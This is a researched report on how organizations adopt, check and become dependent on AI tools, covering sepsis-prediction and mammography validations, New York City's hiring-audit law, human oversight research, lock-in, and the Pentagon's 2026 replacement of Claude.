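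Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is hard to recognize as it develops, and early treatment saves lives. American hospitals had outside reasons to look for help with it, because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international treatment guidelines, strongly recommends screening. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) attribute the broad adoption of automated prediction tools to that recommendation. The recommendation did not endorse any particular software, but software was a convenient way to comply.

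Many hospitals already had a supplier of AI in their health records vendor. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used software from one such vendor, Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a sepsis model that ran inside its records system and scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

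The first independent validation came from one of those customers, the University of Michigan's health system. Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning there, and Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* traces the study to his curiosity about vendors that disclosed little about their tools. In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published their results on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

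Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers found 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. MedCity News (2021) reported this as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a different measure. At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, but software that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

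At that threshold the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned partly to predict what clinicians had already recognized. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A later Michigan study supports this explanation. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the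 model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over a whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when it used data from before they met the criteria for sepsis.

Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model before use, as it should have. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but could not have reduced the number of missed cases, and the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic presenting the 183 patients as a benefit of the model, though the model had found them at the threshold Epic was criticizing.

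Epic had a stronger answer to the charge of secrecy, because its customers' administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs, and it published accuracy figures on a website for customers. In that sense the model was far less opaque than a language model. But hospitals still had little evidence from anyone but Epic about how it performed on patients like theirs.

The model failed in some places but not in others. Across outside validations, its area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could therefore have heard good and accurate reports of the model from another hospital and still have bought a tool that did not work on its own wards.

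In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which used a different method and could be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site. False alarms remained common, and staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one hospital could not safely copy another's settings.

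By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organizations still used the original. The multicentre test appeared in February 2026, about four years after the new version's release, and did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on them for patient care.

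### A mammography trial

The professional norm was different in breast screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Using AI in place of one of them therefore meant departing from accepted practice. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

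The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These cancers are often aggressive and are a good indication of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines their figures with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

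| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. ecancer slightly overstates the difference in interval cancers by calling it a 12% reduction, because the result is statistically compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than standard reading, and it narrowly succeeded.

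The additional detections are harder to interpret. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of the difference, and AI presumably helped to find many of the extra 65 cancers early. But some might never have caused any harm, and the system would then have led to unnecessary treatment. Finding such cancers would also raise the share of cancers found at screening and make AI look better. Later screening rounds should help to show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

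Several Swedish regions began using AI in breast screening before anyone knew the number of interval cancers, the outcome the trial was mainly designed to measure. They already had randomized evidence that AI support did not find fewer cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. By February 2025 the trial had contributed to the use of AI in several regional programmes, according to Svantesson (2025) in *Trial results surpass expectations*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many regions had begun using AI by the time the full results came out.

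### What each profession counted as evidence

Epic's customers could switch on a model inside software they already had, and Lång described adding AI to a Swedish region's existing IT systems as "a rather low bar". Convenience therefore does not explain why the two tools spread so differently.

The two cases differed more in who produced the evidence. Until 2021, most of what hospitals knew about the sepsis model came from Epic, which had also chosen the definition of success. In Sweden, university researchers ran the trial with public and charitable funding. They judged the AI by the cancers that turned up later, regardless of who had or had not suspected them. Sepsis researchers have no equally clear outcome to count, so part of the contrast comes from the diseases.

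The buyers also differed in their ability to demand evidence. Many American hospitals had adopted sepsis prediction tools although, as MedCity News noted, there was little published data on their accuracy. Each hospital therefore had to test the sepsis model itself or trust it, and probably few had a committee like Michigan's. Swedish regions run their own screening programmes and could expect results from a trial within them before changing how they read images.

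Existing norms also placed the burden of proof differently. Because two radiologists had to read each image, anyone who wanted to drop a reader had to show that this was safe. The advice to screen for sepsis made a hospital without a screening method look negligent, but hospitals needed little evidence of how well their method worked. Waiting was also risky in sepsis care, since patients may have died of sepsis that a good tool would have caught.

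Professional norms can speed up the adoption of untested AI or hold it back, depending on what the profession counts as evidence. A profession that accepts a vendor's accuracy figures, a certificate or a payment code helps untested tools spread, while one that expects a randomized trial or a test on local patients delays adoption until that has been done. Radiologists have not always been cautious. In the United States, they widely adopted an earlier kind of computer-aided detection after Medicare began to pay extra for it in the early 2000s. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues examined mammograms from more than 300,000 women and found that it had not improved accuracy.

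The Swedish trial may change what counts as good care. A screening programme that keeps two readers for every image may soon have to explain why it does not use AI. For a while at least, it could reasonably answer that the trial covered only one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and did not test other products.

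## When do safeguards exist on paper without changing how AI is used?

An organization can meet demands for care by adopting a policy, commissioning an audit or appointing a human reviewer. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe two ways such measures can fail. In policy–practice decoupling, the organization does not carry out the policy. A hospital might announce that a committee must approve every AI tool, while its departments keep buying tools without asking. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. The committee might review every tool but read only the vendor's paperwork, and so never discover which tools fail on the hospital's own patients.

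Earlier researchers mostly studied the gap between policy and practice. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) describes a radical reform at Swedish Rail that managers expected to cause near chaos, but trains and supervisors carried on much as before. It also cites research in which companies' market value rose after they adopted an approved practice, whether or not they had implemented it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which draws on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies, concludes that a gap may also emerge unplanned when parts of a firm respond to outside pressure without coordinating.

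The means–ends gap is the greater worry with opaque systems. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, calls a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what organizations do, what causes what, and how large the results are. Suppose a company reviews its hiring software for bias and receives no complaints that year. The review may have removed a bias, there may have been none to remove, or rejected applicants may not have known that software was involved. An inspector can easily confirm that the review took place but not that it reduced the risk, so the inspector will tend to ask for evidence of the review.

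Wijen, writing about environmental and labour standards, argues that improving compliance with a standard can make it less effective at achieving its goals. Uniform, detailed rules make it easier to catch organizations that only pretend to comply, but they fit varied and complicated circumstances badly. Some small farmers said that enforcing Fairtrade's ban on child labour could reduce their families' income and therefore their children's chances of going to school. Wijen's argument is conceptual and the examples only illustrate it, but a similar trade-off applies to AI. A regulator can enforce one standard test for every hospital much more easily than a test suited to each hospital's patients.

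### How a safeguard could shield a system

These gaps might also help an AI system become entrenched. When an organization adopts a visible safeguard, outsiders take it as a sign that the system is under control. The system gains legitimacy, so fewer people ask how it works or when it fails. The organization then builds more of its work around the system without learning much about it.

Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupling depends on people's good faith that an organization does what it says. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude from this that an organization with something to hide will try to avoid inspection, or at least control it. They cite a company whose compliance programme had little connection to how its staff sold products. The programme made the company look respectable while unsound sales practices spread until they were too common to conceal.

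The weakest step in the argument is the claim that legitimacy reduces the demand to understand AI systems, because a safeguard may also produce records that critics can use to ask harder questions. New York City's law on hiring software has had both effects to some degree.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish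 a very poor result and still comply.

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that these employers had posted 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 had posted both. Outsiders cannot tell whether so few postings mean widespread violations, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a missing audit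 means a breach, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

The audits employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result has a reason to withhold it, because the fine is at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. The requirement to publish may therefore hide the audits that the public most needs to see.

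A published audit may also be a poor test of bias. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 of them and found that many lacked demographic data for some applicants, combined data in unclear ways, or used measures that did not match how employers used the tools. Missing data alone can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for women is 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.70. The study found that tools with acceptable published results could often fall below 0.8 once it allowed for applicants like these. An employer can therefore comply with the law without the public learning whether its tool discriminates.

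The city had its own policy–practice gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It relied on complaints to find offenders, but operators at the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Better training will not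 fully solve that problem, because rejected applicants cannot complain about software they do not know was used.

At first, the law probably made hiring software look safer than it was. Gerchick and colleagues quote 2023 news reports that companies now had to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". But researchers, civil-liberties groups and eventually state auditors also scrutinized the law, and used both published and missing audits as evidence against it. Among specialists, the law increased the demand to understand these tools. It may have reassured employers and applicants who read only the headlines. The argument about entrenchment requires that employers asked their vendors fewer questions as a result, and the evidence doesn't show whether they did.

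### Safeguards in government

US federal agencies also have some discretion over which systems their rules cover. Memorandum M-25-21 gave them until 3 April 2026 to document safeguards for high-impact AI. The 2025 inventory describes an earlier period, so an unfinished safeguard in it does not show that an agency missed the deadline. The 2026 inventory is the first that can show whether an agency missed it.

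Even a high completion rate could be misleading, because agencies classify their own systems and can waive some requirements. For example, an agency might have 100 uses of AI that ought to count as high-impact but classify only 40 of them that way. If it completes an impact assessment for 30 of those and waives the assessment for the other 10, it can truthfully report that it has dealt with every use on its high-impact list, although only 30 of the 100 have been assessed. An outsider would have to inspect the uses that the agency left off the list to notice the gap.

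State auditors have found weak oversight of AI in New York's government agencies. A 2025 audit of state agencies found that guardrails had not kept pace with the use of AI, according to Government Technology. A later audit examined New York City, which by then relied on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. This could mean that agencies were reporting more honestly or only using more AI.

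Scholars have given governments little concrete help. In *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, Peters (2026) reviewed 24 studies, eight of which named no specific governance mechanism. Another eight discussed standards, but only two discussed audits and two discussed impact assessments. Peters describes many current practices as symbolic. However, Peters counted what researchers wrote about, and agencies may well do more than academic articles report.

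Paz (2025) argues more generally in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, without new data, that organizations learn to design their systems around regulatory categories, so compliance can increase while harm moves somewhere less visible. Under New York's law, an employer can take a tool out of scope by saying that a person gives its score no more weight than the interview.

### Can people do the checking?

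Many AI policies rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. People judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly, often overriding it when it is right and following it when it is wrong. Green's argument also illustrates the proposed link between safeguards and legitimacy. He argued that the policies do harm because the promise of human oversight helps governments defend faulty systems and blame frontline staff when those systems fail.

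Even a diligent reviewer can make matters worse. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, so review reduces errors only if *f* is less than *cp* / (1 − *p*). For example, if the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer corrects half of them but overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, review removes 10 errors and adds about 20, raising the total to about 30. Review would reduce errors in this case only if the reviewer overturned less than about 1% of correct decisions. Yet the agency would see about 30 interventions and might take them as proof that its safeguard was working. This calculation treats all errors as equal, though, and preventing one disaster may justify many small mistakes.

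Some experiments support Green. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened job applicants. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. That result matters for New York's law, which can release an employer from its duties once a person has enough influence over the decision.

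Other evidence on human oversight is more encouraging. For a time, a technical fault gave staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff were experienced and had other information about each family. In three Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Civil servants in a later experiment were not, perhaps because a national scandal over discriminatory fraud detection had just made them wary.

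Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better, which helps to reconcile the results above. As systems improve, then, a reviewer who sees only what the system sees will probably add less and less, while one with independent information, like the hotline staff, has a better chance of helping. An organization can also measure the combined result, as the researchers in the Swedish mammography trial did, instead of assuming that it is safe.

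### Who owns the decision?

A reviewer also needs the authority to act on a problem, and in many companies it is unclear who has it. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 775 leaders that the Conference Board, a business research group, published in November 2026. Nearly two-thirds said their organizations used AI across several functions or had built it deeply into daily work, but 37% said that ownership of leadership decisions about AI was inconsistent or unclear. The Conference Board also warned that leaders may tire of reviewing growing volumes of AI-generated work. That fatigue could weaken any safeguard that depends on their attention.

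Organizations that used AI more heavily seemed to be better governed. In one survey, 85% of respondents in organizations where AI was highly integrated reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% where organizations were still exploring it. Perhaps companies assign responsibility only as they come to rely on AI, so dependence comes before safeguards. Or companies that assign responsibility early may find it easier to expand their use of AI. The survey alone can't show which explanation is right. "Clear ownership or formal governance" could also mean either a named manager who can switch a system off or a policy that nobody reads, so the figures don't show whether governance changed how AI was used.

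Companies that build AI can have a different kind of gap, between the methods they value and the way they present their products. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage AI startups. Many said they valued careful methods but used hyped language with investors and clients, who often could not judge the technology. One felt obliged to show accuracy above 90%. If the right answer was not among the model's top three guesses often enough to reach that figure, the company could count the top five instead. Another trained a model on more varied data so that it would work for more people, then found that its scores looked poor beside those of competitors with easier data.

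In these accounts, practice inside the company was better than its public image, the reverse of the usual pattern of decoupling. Entrepreneurs have an interest in describing their own work as rigorous, but if they are right, outside demands for an impressive number can put careful companies at a disadvantage. Most of the entrepreneurs welcomed privacy rules, which matched their values. They accepted that patients needed protection but resented the US approval process for medical AI as slow and expensive, and some looked for grey areas that would let them avoid it.

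### When commitments become real

A symbolic safeguard can become a real one. After the civil-rights legislation of the 1960s, for example, many American employers created equal-opportunity offices, some mainly for show. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe Lauren Edelman's 1992 finding that the people hired to run these offices tried to do the job anyway. They worked out what compliance should mean, and practice began to change.

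Later research suggests that safeguards work better when someone is responsible for them. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Those that made a person or committee responsible for diversity saw the broadest increases in the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training on its own did little. If AI governance works similarly, the 37% of leaders who report unclear ownership have identified a serious weakness that employers could fix without technical knowledge of AI.

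Outside pressure can also help organizations follow their own safeguards. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a survey of 302 senior financial executives, who were less likely to ignore their company's ethics code in strategic decisions when suppliers, customers or shareholders pressed them to follow it. Courts can check whether a formal safeguard works in practice. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that this review was little more than a symbolic act, treated the decisions as automated, and held that the drivers were entitled to an explanation.

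Edelman and colleagues (2011) examined 1,024 American employment-discrimination opinions and found that federal judges increasingly accepted the existence of a grievance procedure or anti-discrimination policy as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. An employer that expects this deference has a reason to maintain a respectable procedure and less reason to find out what it achieves.

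Outside auditors have at least changed the enforcement agency's plans in New York. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. Since then the city has given it more money, staff and technical expertise, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to make an inventory of such tools now. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law was already making employers cautious, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York while keeping them elsewhere. Stricter enforcement should lead to more published audits, but it may not make the remaining tools any fairer, since an employer can still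 satisfy the law by publishing an audit that shows unfair results.

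## Why is an AI system hard to remove once an organization depends on it?

A system can become entrenched through people's beliefs about it or through the practical difficulty of replacing it, and the two usually grow together.

### From habit to necessity

Tolbert and Zucker's three stages (habitualization, objectification and sedimentation) describe how a practice spreads through a field, but something similar can happen inside one office. Suppose a few caseworkers in a benefits office start using AI to summarize long case files. At first this is only a habit, and they could stop without anyone noticing. Their managers see that they finish more cases and begin to recommend the summaries to everyone, saying that summaries save time and treat every file alike. The office adds this justification to its training material and raises the daily target from 12 cases to 18. New caseworkers learn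 the reasons for the summaries without having seen the problem they solved. A few years later, most of the staff have never read a whole file, and they discuss which summary product to buy but not whether to use one.

The higher target matters as much as the belief. It leaves caseworkers without time to read the files, so even those who distrust the system's summaries have to use them.

*The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (Zucker, 1977) tested how a shared justification makes a practice last. Participants sat in a dark room and estimated how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but in the dark it seems to drift, so people rely heavily on what others say. Zucker told some participants only that they were working with another person, and told others that they belonged to an organization in which their partner held the post of "light operator". Participants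 passed on the partner's estimates to newcomers more faithfully when the partner held a post, and they were slower to change them when someone later gave different ones. The participants could not check the right answer, and people who use an opaque AI system often cannot either, although judging a light for a few minutes is very different from deciding benefit claims.

### Work built around the system

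Staff who regularly use an AI system write prompts for it, connect it to their records, and set up automated steps that depend on its outputs. The organization may also reduce staffing or promise customers faster replies. Each change can be sensible, but replacing the system then means finding and redoing all of them. A long contract can add an exit fee, which the buyer might have negotiated away at the start.

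Other organizations' choices can also make a system harder to leave. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled buyers who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose government departments are choosing between AI suppliers A and B, and each supplier better suits half of them. A department gains 10 units of value from using the supplier that suits it, and 2 units for every other department that already uses its supplier, because they can share tools and advice. A department suited to A will buy from B once B leads by six departments, since 6 × 2 is more than 10. If the two kinds of department arrive at random, one supplier will reach that lead after 36 purchases on average, and every later department will choose it.

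The winner depends on the order in which the departments happened to buy. It may also be the worse choice in the long run, because a technology that starts well but improves slowly can shut out one that would have overtaken it. This is path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Unlike an information cascade, it persists even when somebody publishes better evidence, because using what everyone else uses has real advantages.

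The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that early choices are especially hard to reverse in public institutions. Unlike a firm, a tax office does not risk losing customers to a rival if it keeps a bad system. Officials often leave their posts before the long-term results appear, and the people who benefit from an arrangement can use their authority to protect it. He also argued that the complexity and opacity of politics make it hard for people to learn from mistakes. An opaque AI system makes such learning even harder for a government agency.

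The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in is common. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that there was little good evidence for its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard's survival despite a better layout. They also noted that keeping an inferior technology is not a mistake if switching would cost more than it gained. A long-lived AI system is therefore not necessarily entrenched, since many will stay in use because they work. AI may also make switching easier, because coding agents can rewrite some of the connections that tie an organization to its old supplier, though they are less help in finding out whether the new system makes different mistakes.

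### The people who remember how

An organization can also become dependent by losing the people who could do the work without AI. Suppose an agency introduces a system when all its staff can do the job unaided, 15% of them leave each year, and their replacements learn the job only with AI. After *n* years, the share of staff who once did the job unaided is 0.85ⁿ, or about 52% after four years and 20% after ten.

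Small teams are at more risk than these averages suggest. If only three people know a procedure, and each is equally likely to leave in any year, the chance that all three have left is about 11% after four years and 52% after ten. In practice, newer employees tend to leave sooner than experienced ones, so the knowledge may last longer. But it may disappear much faster if the agency uses the time saved by AI as a reason to cut jobs.

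People who stay can lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the clinics introduced the system, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the drop, but a drop this large in such a short period is worrying.

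Some skills seem to last better than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Office work that people hand to AI is mostly mental, so they may not retain their skill at it as well as the pilots retained their ability to handle the aircraft.

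An organization may not discover that its staff have lost skills until it removes the system. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied an accounting company that stopped using software for managing clients' fixed assets. Its accountants found that they no longer knew how to do parts of the work, although they could relearn them. Relearning takes time, which a hospital or a benefits office may not have if its system fails suddenly. Regular practice without the AI would help, but it would reduce the savings the organization bought the system to achieve.

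### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that these mechanisms create. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose an agency could replace an AI system for $50,000 in its first month, but for $2 million after three years of building work around it. In the third year, the agency discovers that the system's errors cost it $300,000 a year. Switching would save $1.5 million over the next five years, which is less than the $2 million it would cost, so the agency does better by keeping the faulty system. Spending the $50,000 at the start would have been worthwhile if anyone had known about the errors. This calculation excludes harm to people outside the agency. If wrongly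 rejected applicants lose a total of another $300,000 a year, switching is worthwhile for society but still not for the agency.

The dilemma is weaker where errors appear quickly, as in invoice processing, because the organization finds them while the system is still easy to remove. It is more serious for rare failures and for effects that take years to develop, such as skill loss. Frequent updates make it worse because evidence about earlier versions goes out of date.

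### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to remove an AI model from systems it was using in a war. Defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By February 2026 it was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) cites an official who said a key reason was that Claude was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the military's cloud service. The Pentagon thus came to depend on one supplier partly because Claude fit its existing equipment.

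The order to remove Claude arose from the dispute over Anthropic's terms for military use. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for no more than six months, to allow a "seamless transition".

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The personnel office blocked access to Claude at once, and within a week the Treasury's staff could no longer use it. The court record does not show how much work this disrupted, but blocking a website or a chatbot is far easier than removing a model from other software. Health department staff received instructions on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests the department did not yet know what relied on Claude.

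Before the order, the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools. People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that replacing Claude could take three months, or perhaps twelve or longer. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacements behaved as expected.

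One of the systems involved was Maven, a Palantir platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, says Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of the software. A contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the order also covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The military used Claude mainly to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports.

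A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows, and developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One contractor complained that the department had only just got its operators comfortable with AI. Others complied because they feared for their careers, and some offices went back to searching data with Excel. These are anonymous accounts from people who mostly liked Claude, so they may exaggerate the difficulty. But the return to Excel is evidence that some staff could still do the work without AI, even if it took longer.

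The deadline for removing Claude moved twice. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August, but a memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer in early March allowed 180 days, which meant 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found that a nearly identical memorandum of 2 April had restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Contractors also had to remove Claude from their defence work, but software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor might not know that a program relied on Claude.

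*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Pentagon units could apply to keep using Claude for critical operations after the six-month ramp-down if they had "no viable alternative" and submitted a plan for managing the risk. A government contracts lawyer expected a flurry of requests.

Meanwhile the department looked for replacements. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It had begun comparing models in early March with 25 heavy users of AI across five regional commands. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that testers got better results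 by adjusting the prompts to each model. A senior official said users had objected less than expected to trying the alternatives, but the official would not share the measurements. Users' preferences can help in choosing a convenient tool, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a model misses something important in an intelligence report.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the transition away from Anthropic was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. The work was still unfinished when the August target passed. On 10 September, Michael put the figure at about 90% and said that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). ChatGPT and Grok had replaced Claude there, and Michael said that Maven's users liked the new ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok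 far faster. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to describe the change as painless, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven, but nobody has pointed to an operation that failed because of it.

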